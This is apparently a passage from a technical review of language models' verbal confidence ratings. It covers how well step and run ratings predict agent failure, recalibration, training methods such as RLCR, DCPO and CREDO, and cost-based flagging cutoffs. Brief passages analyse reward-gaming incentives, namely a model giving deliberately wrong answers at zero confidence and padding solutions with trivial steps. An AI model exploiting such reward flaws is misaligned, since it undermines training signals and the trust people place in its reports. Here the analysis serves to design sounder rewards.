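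A team that plans to use step ratings should therefore run the test on its own model, prompt and type of problem before choosing a cutoff. If the AUROC within position is close to 0.5, changing the cutoff will only change how many steps the system flags, and the flags will be little better than a random selection.

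## Ratings during long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a command line. One step usually consists of reasoning, an action and the tool's result. Unlike a step in a mathematics solution, a web search doesn't make a claim that is true or false. A rating for a search could estimate the chance that it will find something useful, that the current line of search will lead to the answer, or that the agent will eventually succeed. A speculative search can deserve a low rating even when the agent's overall chances are good, because the agent can try other searches if this one fails.

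*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) argues that research on model uncertainty, most of which still concerns single questions, should move to interactive agents. For someone flagging steps, the main question is whether a low rating partway through a task predicts failure.

### Ratings in web research

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered 200 questions from BrowseComp (whose answers are hard to find on the web), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of about 25,800 runs. In each run, the model could search, read web pages and make up to 80 tool calls, and it gave a rating from 0 to 100 at every step.

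To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers measured progress as a percentage of the finished run and used only runs with at least 11 steps. The table shows each model's AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
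| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end of the run. Halfway through, neither the ratings nor any of the four signals based on token probabilities averaged more than 0.60, and all of them were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. Using the lowest rating so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than the rating alone. A live system would also be unable to identify the halfway point during a run, a problem this analysis avoids.

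Li and colleagues also compared the final rating with agreement between eight complete runs, using two models. A single final rating generally separated success from failure better than agreement did, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best agreement measure did better for both models.

At the halfway point, the average rating was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, the average rating had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the halfway gap, because the main prompt asked how likely the action was to retrieve relevant information. A rating of 90 for a useful search can therefore be right even if the run later fails.

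The prompt's wording could also explain the low halfway AUROC, so the researchers tried two prompts that asked about the final answer. The model gave one rating before each tool call and the other in a separate call. With Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets, both ratings were again weak early and much better at the end. But both prompts asked for the chance of success if the agent continued along its current path, not if it could change direction.

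### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early ratings to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent has to name someone (Francis L. Bartels) who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Action | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70 |
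| 2 | Search for the same thing in different words | 65 |
| 3 | Search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | Search for a laureate's headmaster who became an ambassador | 55 |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85 |
| 6 | Search for Nobel winners among former pupils of Mfantsipim School | 90 |
| 7 | Open a page to confirm the answer | 95 |

The agent changed direction at steps 3 and 4. The search at step 4 had the lowest rating of the run, yet it produced the lead that solved the task. A cutoff of 40 would have flagged nothing, a cutoff of 60 only that step, and a cutoff of 80 all four searches before the breakthrough.

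To see how often agents switch approach, the researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In a check against 200 hand-labelled runs, the switches this method detected were almost always real, but it missed about a quarter of all switches. It found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

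Ratings became more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between rating and success stayed below 0.15 in every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could cause both more switching and worse ratings, so the researchers split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by difficulty. From just before the last switch to five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

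This rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so ratings might improve even without any switching. The final ratings could reflect either the switching or the extra evidence. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, they were 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

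### Command-line and coding tasks

Early ratings were more useful when agents worked at a command line. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent runs commands and reads their output.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
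| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The proposed reason is that a bad command can delete or alter files the agent needs later, while a line of search can be dropped without consequences, so early mistakes with commands are more likely to decide the outcome. Agents also switched paths less often on TerminalBench, in 50% of runs compared with 86.8% on BrowseComp.

The switching figures don't fully support this explanation. Agents switched even less often on Humanity's Last Exam, in 36.9% of runs, but GLM-4.7's ratings partway through a run had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62 on the three research benchmarks, which include that exam. Runs on Humanity's Last Exam averaged only 13.5 steps, though, and the AUROC was calculated from longer runs, which may have contained more switches.

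Another study of coding agents found weaker signals. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model, read each unfinished run and estimated the chance of success. Estimates made halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, these figures are imprecise, but two of the three are close to chance.

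The estimates also fell over the course of both successful and failed runs, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while its actual success rate was 27%. A cutoff of 40% would have flagged most of Claude's runs at the later point, because an average of 17% means that at least 57% of the estimates were below 40%. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.52 at that point, so the flags would have been little better than random.

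An early signal can also look useful because it tracks task difficulty. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 runs by coding agents, using trained monitors instead of stated ratings. After 20,000 tokens, the neural monitor did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The TerminalBench figures combine runs on different tasks, so they may also partly reflect task difficulty.

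A signal that identifies hard tasks can justify giving up on them, but it isn't evidence that a fresh attempt would go better. In 216 of the 224 settings that Srinivasan and colleagues simulated, letting agents continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average than stopping some runs early and starting again.

Stopping a run without restarting it can still save money. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on finished coding runs and used it to end runs that were likely to fail. On one benchmark, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successful runs. On a benchmark with more expensive tasks, the saving was up to 31%, or 48% with a different model as the monitor.

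A separate monitor may also help in web research. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 look for signs of trouble in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own ratings. At the end, GLM-4.7's own ratings were better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

### Cutoffs of 80 and 90

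For the research tasks, Li and colleagues also report results for predicting failure whenever a run is rated below 80 or below 90. On average, 62% of runs failed, so flagging every run would have a precision of 0.62. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and is approximate, because their figures are averages over models and benchmarks.

| Cutoff | Point in the run | Precision | Recall | Share of successful runs flagged |
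|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Halfway | 0.68 | 0.62 | 48% |
| 90 | Halfway | 0.64 | 0.96 | 88% |
| 80 | End | 0.95 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 90 | End | 0.88 | 0.76 | 17% |

Halfway through, a cutoff of 90 flags nearly every run, and its precision is only two percentage points higher than if every run were flagged. A cutoff of 80 raises that gain to six points, but it flags almost half of the runs that would have succeeded. Even these small gains are uncertain, because only 31% of runs in the calibration comparison succeeded, so 69% failed. If the precision figures cover the same runs, neither halfway cutoff is more precise than flagging at random.

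At the end of a task, cutoffs of 80 and 90 are both useful. A cutoff of 80 rarely flags a correct answer but misses 54% of the failures, while 90 finds three quarters of them with more false alarms. A cutoff of 40 would miss at least as many failures as 80 does.

The high precision at the end depends partly on how often these agents fail. If only 20% of runs failed, and each cutoff still flagged the same share of failed runs and the same share of successful runs, precision would fall to about 0.74 for a cutoff of 80 and 0.53 for a cutoff of 90.

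### Reflecting during a run or restarting after it

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent finish and then asks it to rate its confidence in its answer. If the rating is below a cutoff, the agent starts again, with a limit of ten attempts. In one version, the new prompt lists the earlier answers as incorrect.

On BrowseComp, this version raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 33.8% to 54.5%, with an average of 3.9 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, the method scored 54.3%, below the majority vote's 59.9%. Restarting without listing the earlier answers scored 59.2%, so telling the model that its answers were wrong may have steered it away from some correct ones.

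Ou and colleagues needed a high cutoff because the ratings were inflated. Answers rated below 70 were almost never right, but even those rated 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time. In two of their worked examples, a rating of 92 led to a restart, though the rejected answer was correct in one of them.

The other method, AUQ, acts before each step. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts whenever it proposes an action, and keeps both in its memory. If the confidence is below the cutoff, the agent reads its explanation, generates three alternatives and chooses one to carry out by combining agreement with stated confidence.

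Li and colleagues compared the two methods using two models on all three research benchmarks. For a similar number of steps, restarting after a low final rating was more accurate than AUQ in every comparison, and its accuracy kept rising with more attempts. They recommend restarting for web research, partly because agents already change direction without being told to.

The comparison probably understates what AUQ can do, because it used a cutoff of 80. Zhang and colleagues used 85 by default and 95 for research tasks. In research tasks, they applied the method to the plan that divides a topic into sub-questions, not to every search. When they compared four cutoffs from 80 to 95, 80 had the lowest success rate, whether the agent could see its full history or only recent steps. With the full history, raising the cutoff from 85 to 90 increased the success rate from 87.9% to 92.1%. It also increased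 the rate of reflection from 36% to 77%, which roughly doubled the number of model calls.

In the AUQ paper's own tests, the method raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of the 140 ALFWorld tasks, AUQ completed 20 (14.3%) that the ordinary agent had failed, and failed 5 (3.6%) that the ordinary agent had completed. Some of the gain comes from extra computation, since sampling six actions at every step and taking a majority vote reached 69.5% on ALFWorld and 37.1% on WebShop. On research reports, AUQ raised the score of an existing system using Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100, with the same model as the judge.

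AUQ also has a risk that its developers call "delusional confirmation", in which reflection leads the agent to accept a wrong plan. Reflection raised the agent's confidence more than 90% of the time at every cutoff, and often by more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. A higher rating after reflection therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence that the agent has fixed the problem.

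## Correcting the ratings by recalibration and training

A developer who has steps labelled correct or incorrect can correct a model's ratings by replacing each rating with the share of labelled steps at that rating that were correct. A developer who can also change the model's weights can train it to give better ratings.

### Recalibrating with labelled steps

Recalibration uses only the written ratings and some labels, so it works with closed models. Histogram binning sorts the ratings into groups and replaces each rating with the share of correct steps in its group. Isotonic regression does the same but never lets the corrected value fall as the raw rating rises. If a higher rating has a lower share of correct steps than the rating below it, the method pools the two groups. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw rating r, with two parameters:

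corrected rating = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × r + b)))

The table shows all three methods applied to 500 invented steps, 39 of them wrong. For Platt scaling, the best fit is a = 0.0822 and b = −4.90.

| Raw rating | Steps | Correct | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 85 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
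| 95 | 180 | 171 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Histogram binning gives steps rated 80 a higher probability of being correct than steps rated 85, probably by chance because there are so few steps. Isotonic regression removes this inversion. Platt scaling needs the fewest labels but can be wrong where the data don't follow its curve. For a rating of 60 it gives 0.51, although 12 of the 20 steps with that rating (0.60) were correct. Twenty steps are too few to show which value is better, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.78.

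Low ratings matter most for flagging and are usually the rarest, so it makes sense to label additional low-rated steps. The extra labeling doesn't bias histogram binning when each rating has its own group. The developer should test the mapping on problems not used to fit it, and keep all steps of a solution in the same set, because errors within a solution are related. A new prompt, model or type of problem requires a new mapping.

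### What recalibration changes

Platt scaling keeps the order of the ratings whenever a is positive, so the AUROC in the example stays at 0.770. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.774 by creating a tie, and histogram binning raises it to 0.777 by swapping two groups. Both gains are measured on the steps used for fitting and might disappear on new ones.

Recalibration changes what a cutoff means. In the example, flagging everything below 85 selects 60 steps with the raw ratings and 120 after isotonic regression. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, 55% of the steps rated 30 were correct. Recalibration would turn that rating into 55, so a cutoff of 40 would no longer flag any of them. Raising the cutoff to 60 would flag the same 20 steps as before. Recalibration therefore finds no new errors, but it lets the developer read a cutoff as the estimated chance that a step is correct.

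Recalibration also can't separate steps that have the same rating. Four of the 200 steps rated 100 are wrong, and any mapping that uses only the rating gives all 200 the same value. To distinguish the four from the rest, the developer needs another input, such as the step's position or its lowest token probability, or a model that rates them differently.

### Using the movement of step ratings

In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence in the final answer from how step ratings change during a solution. They tested Qwen-7B on 432 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and on two rewritten versions of each question.

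The researchers first smoothed the ratings. One rule caps each rating at the lowest earlier rating plus a small margin, so confidence can't jump after a doubtful step. They then measured the margin by which the sequence satisfied a condition written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity changes over time. One condition is that confidence eventually exceeds a level τ, and its score is the highest rating minus τ. If the ratings are 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 and τ is 0.6, the score is 0.4. Other conditions require that confidence never falls sharply or that it changes little between steps. The researchers chose τ and similar settings on a validation set, so this method also needs labels.

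The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's self-evaluations was 0.692 for a single overall rating and 0.542 for the average of the step ratings. Histogram binning lowered the single rating's ECE to 0.095, and the best version of the "eventually exceeds τ" score had an ECE of 0.077. The difference between these last two results is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.069 for histogram binning.

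The Brier scores are less encouraging, since the best one for self-evaluation was 0.234 and rating every answer 0.5 would give 0.25 whatever the model's accuracy. The paper's text gives another version's Brier score as 0.056, but that is its ECE, and its Brier score was 0.253.

Mao and colleagues checked the scores only against final answers. A single low rating may not affect a score that depends on the highest rating, so such a score is a poor guide to which step went wrong.

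### Why the Brier loss rewards honest ratings

Training needs a loss that a model can't reduce by misstating its confidence. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier loss has this property. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states c, then

expected loss = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

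The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. For p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a rating of 0.7, 0.25 for a rating of 0.5, and 0.30 for a rating of 1.

Stating the true probability of being correct does not minimize the expected absolute error |c − z|, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected error is 0.42 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 for a stated confidence of 1. A model trained to minimize this error would learn to state full confidence whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

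### Rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty in a method called RLCR:

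reward = z − (c − z)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

A model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would score 0, while an honest answer with an 80% chance of being right would average −0.16. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule, can again favor the deliberately wrong answer, even with the reward for correctness, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19.

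Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67.

Other signals ranked answers better than plain RLCR. In mathematics, a separate classifier that read the solutions had an AUROC of 0.78 and the same ECE as plain RLCR. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36, which recalibration may be able to correct.

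### Separating the two rewards

At its optimum, RLCR's formula favours both correct answers and calibrated ratings, but the two goals can conflict during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove this for an overconfident model whose more confident solutions are right more often. Training for correctness makes those solutions more likely and so raises average confidence, but calibration requires lowering average confidence, which makes the same solutions less likely.

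DCPO applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the rating tokens. The confidence reward is −|c − t|, where c is the model's rating. The target t combines the correctness of this answer with the share of correct answers among several samples for the same question, which makes t less noisy.

Absolute error is a questionable choice. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.85, whereas with squared error it would state 0.70.

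Two other groups compared RLCR and DCPO with correctness-only training: Wang and colleagues, in their study of confidence priors, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. All three groups trained Qwen3-8B on versions of the same mathematics dataset but used different test sets. Each cell shows accuracy and ECE.

| Study | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
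| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

DCPO was at least as accurate as correctness-only training in all three studies, while RLCR was less accurate in two of them. DCPO's calibration was less dependable. In the study by Fan and colleagues, its ECE was higher than that of a model with no calibration training.

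RLCR reduced accuracy more on some difficult tasks. Ma and colleagues report a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, although this is only about two of its 30 problems. On a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. Requesting a rating may itself reduce accuracy, because their correctness-only model averaged 60.4% in mathematics when it didn't have to give one.

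### Training only the rating

Developers can also train the rating by ordinary fine-tuning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. In the method of Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, the model answers a question, and software reads the probability qᵢ that it assigns to each possible rating i from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier loss over all these ratings:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (z − i/100)²

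Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the rating 90, 0.3 to 80 and 0.1 to 20. The loss is 0.082 if the answer is right and 0.682 if it is wrong. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the rating closest to the true chance of being right.

The average ECE on five datasets fell after training on HotpotQA, from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. The reductions were smaller on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen's ECE barely changed (0.131 to 0.130).

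Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used an even simpler target. They sampled ten answers to each grade-school mathematics question and trained the model to state the share that were right. Their method resembles that of Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), but sets a target for each question instead of each type of question. For Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%.

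A low ECE can mean little, because training can lower it even when the target ratings contain no information about which questions the model can answer. When Jang and colleagues assigned the targets at random as a control, the ECE was only 0.05 higher than with the correct targets, and still about half the untrained model's.

### Ratings before and after thinking

*CALIBER* trains a model to rate its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it answers. The target for the first rating is the share of sampled solutions to the question that were right, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer was right. Training uses the squared error between each rating and its target, and the reward also includes the answer's correctness.

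The researchers compared this method with simplified versions of other methods under the same training conditions. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 for RLCR. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method had a slightly better ECE than RLCR (0.022 compared with 0.029) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.797 compared with 0.807). The researchers used the same mathematics test set to choose which version of each trained model to report, so all of these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

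Another method in the comparison asked only for a rating before the answer. With the larger model, its ECE was 0.023 but its AUROC was 0.508. The ratings roughly matched the model's overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The result most relevant to flagging is how far the rating moved during a solution. On three question-answering datasets outside the training data, the smaller model raised its rating by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small, even though the model had special training and could draw on its whole solution.

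### Why calibration can improve without better ranking

Wang and colleagues found that training with RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. They attribute this to the untrained model's tendency to use a few high ratings. Reinforcement learning rewards only the ratings the model writes, so the model learns little about those it rarely uses.

Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes rating i, uᵢ the expected reward for that rating, and J the average reward over all ratings. The gradient that changes the model's preference for rating i is

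πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right and gives a confidence rating of either 95 or 40. The expected Brier loss is 0.5425 for a rating of 95 and 0.24 for a rating of 40. The gradient towards 40 is 0.003 if the model writes 40 only 1% of the time, and about 25 times as large, 0.076, if it writes the two ratings equally often. Training estimates this gradient from a few samples. With eight samples per question, a rating with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing at all.

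The model can still reduce its calibration error by switching from one common rating to another, for example from 95 to 80 on every question. That brings its average confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that, after RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

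The effect is a tendency, and ranking sometimes improves. In the same study's final tests, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.82 in mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. The loss in *ConfTuner* has a gradient of the same form, but it covers every possible rating, not only the sampled ones.

### CalibSFT and CREDO

Wang and colleagues propose a stage of fine-tuning, CalibSFT, that teaches the model a wide spread of ratings before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers per question and set the target for each answer to

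target = 0.5 × share of right answers + 0.5 × z

If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the target is 0.70 for the right ones and 0.20 for the wrong ones, so the average over all the answers is still 0.40. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew equal numbers of answers for each target value. They trained the model on the ratings of all answers but on the reasoning of correct answers only, so it wouldn't learn to imitate mistakes.

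Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved ECE, AUROC and accuracy for all five methods tested. For RLCR in mathematics, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. CalibSFT alone was less effective. On general reasoning questions, it lowered the untrained model's AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so it works better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a replacement.

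CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, does away with the written number. It adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence (H) and one for low confidence (L), and computes

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This resembles the P(True) self-check, but the researchers train the value directly. Because c varies smoothly with the model's weights, they can calculate exactly how each weight should change to reduce the squared error, without relying on the model to sample a better rating. The gradient shrinks when c is close to 0 or 1, so a model that starts nearly certain would still learn slowly. CREDO also counts attempts more heavily when the confidence and the outcome disagree, such as confident mistakes.

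In a mathematics comparison with one training run per method, CREDO had an accuracy of 75.3%, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 68.2%, 0.167 and 0.837 for RLCR. Training the same two tokens only through a reward lowered AUROC to 0.869 and raised ECE to 0.262, so most of the calibration gain depended on the direct training.

CREDO also produces far fewer tied ratings. In mathematics, its ratings allowed 372 different cutoffs, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. The drawback is that the developer must be able to train the model and read its token probabilities whenever the model is in use.

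### What training reveals about internal confidence

Training may partly work by getting a model to state information that it already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* uses a reward of 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. Training with it lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The researchers also decoded the model's internal activations at the point where it writes the rating. Before training, right and wrong answers both led mostly to high ratings. After training, wrong answers led to low ones, but the overall structure of the activations stayed much the same. This fits the idea that the model already had the information, but it doesn't rule out that training created some of it.

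Fan and colleagues provide more direct support. The written ratings of a model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.820. Averaging the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities, raised this to 0.886. In a similar model, a small classifier attached at the point where the rating would appear reached 0.902. The written ratings were therefore missing useful information that the model contained. Damani and colleagues found less to recover in a different model, where a simple probe had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.65 in mathematics.

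### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

The table compares models trained for calibration with models trained only for correctness, on tasks outside the training data. The value before each arrow is for correctness-only training, and the value after it is for calibration training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Training data | Test data | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
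| RLCR | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| RLCR | Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5 → 50.9 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | GPQA | 38.6 → 38.2 | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | GPQA | 59.9 → 58.0 | 0.40 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Mathematics | Eight other datasets | 43.9 → 45.7 | 0.52 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.71 |

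Calibration transfers better than ranking. The smaller CALIBER model had a low ECE on science questions, but with an AUROC of 0.59, its ratings hardly help to pick out wrong answers. CREDO's calibration also transferred in one direction that Fan and colleagues tested. After training on programming, its ECE in mathematics was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

Calibration training can also make a model much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. In the *CALIBER* comparison, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 42.8% of the GPQA questions correctly after RLCR, compared with 59.9% after correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues tested a variant of RLCR in which they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This step raised its AUROC in mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after correctness-only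 training. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on other tasks before adopting a model with better ratings.

### Training on answers instead of steps

All of these methods trained models on whether their final answers were right, and none of the experiments tested ratings of single steps. The closest is a second experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, which trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward for a correct answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. The researchers didn't check whether the marker appeared at the step that was wrong, and the reward didn't depend on where it appeared.

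The formulas would also work with step labels, since z could record whether a step was correct. But wrong steps are rare, so a model that gives every step the same high rating already has a low Brier loss, which weakens the training signal. Balancing the ratings, as CalibSFT does for answers, might help.

Rewarding step ratings during reinforcement learning could also change how the model writes its solutions. If every step earned RLCR's reward, the model could gain by adding trivial steps it was sure to get right. A separate scorer, like the one Mavi and colleagues trained on labelled steps, avoids this problem because it doesn't write the steps it rates.

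## Choosing the threshold

A step with a 90% chance of being right may be worth checking in a drug-dose calculation but not in a draft quiz question. The best threshold depends on how much time or money a check takes and how much harm a missed error does, so even perfectly calibrated ratings don't determine it. A developer who can't estimate these can instead choose a threshold that fits a review budget, catches a target share of errors, or limits how many errors go unflagged.

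### The cost rule

Suppose that checking a step costs K and missing a wrong step costs L, both in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. Assume for now that a check always finds and fixes an error. If a step has a probability p of being right, flagging it costs K, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Flagging is cheaper when

p < 1 − K/L

If a check takes 3 minutes and a missed error causes an hour of rework, K/L is 0.05 and the cutoff is 95. If a missed error causes only 5 minutes of rework, K/L is 0.6 and the cutoff is 40. Using a cutoff of 40 on calibrated ratings therefore implies that a check takes 60% as long as the rework from a missed error. If it takes 10% as long, the cutoff should be 90.

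If a model instead rates the chance that a step contains an error, the system should flag ratings above K/L. A cutoff of 40 then implies that a check is 40% as bad as a missed error, rather than the 60% it would imply if the model rated the chance that the step is correct.

When checks miss some errors, the cutoff should be lower, so that fewer steps are flagged. If a check finds only a share s of the errors, the cutoff becomes 1 − K/(s × L). For example, when K/L is 0.05, the cutoff is 95% if checks find every error and 90% if they find half. It should be lower still if checks also introduce errors into correct steps.

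*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) credits this way of setting a threshold to Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001). Chow studied pattern recognition with a "reject option", which lets a system decline to classify an item when its best guess isn't likely enough to be right. Flagging a step is the same decision, except that the step is checked instead of rejected.

The same rule appears in a proposal for testing language models. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

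p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

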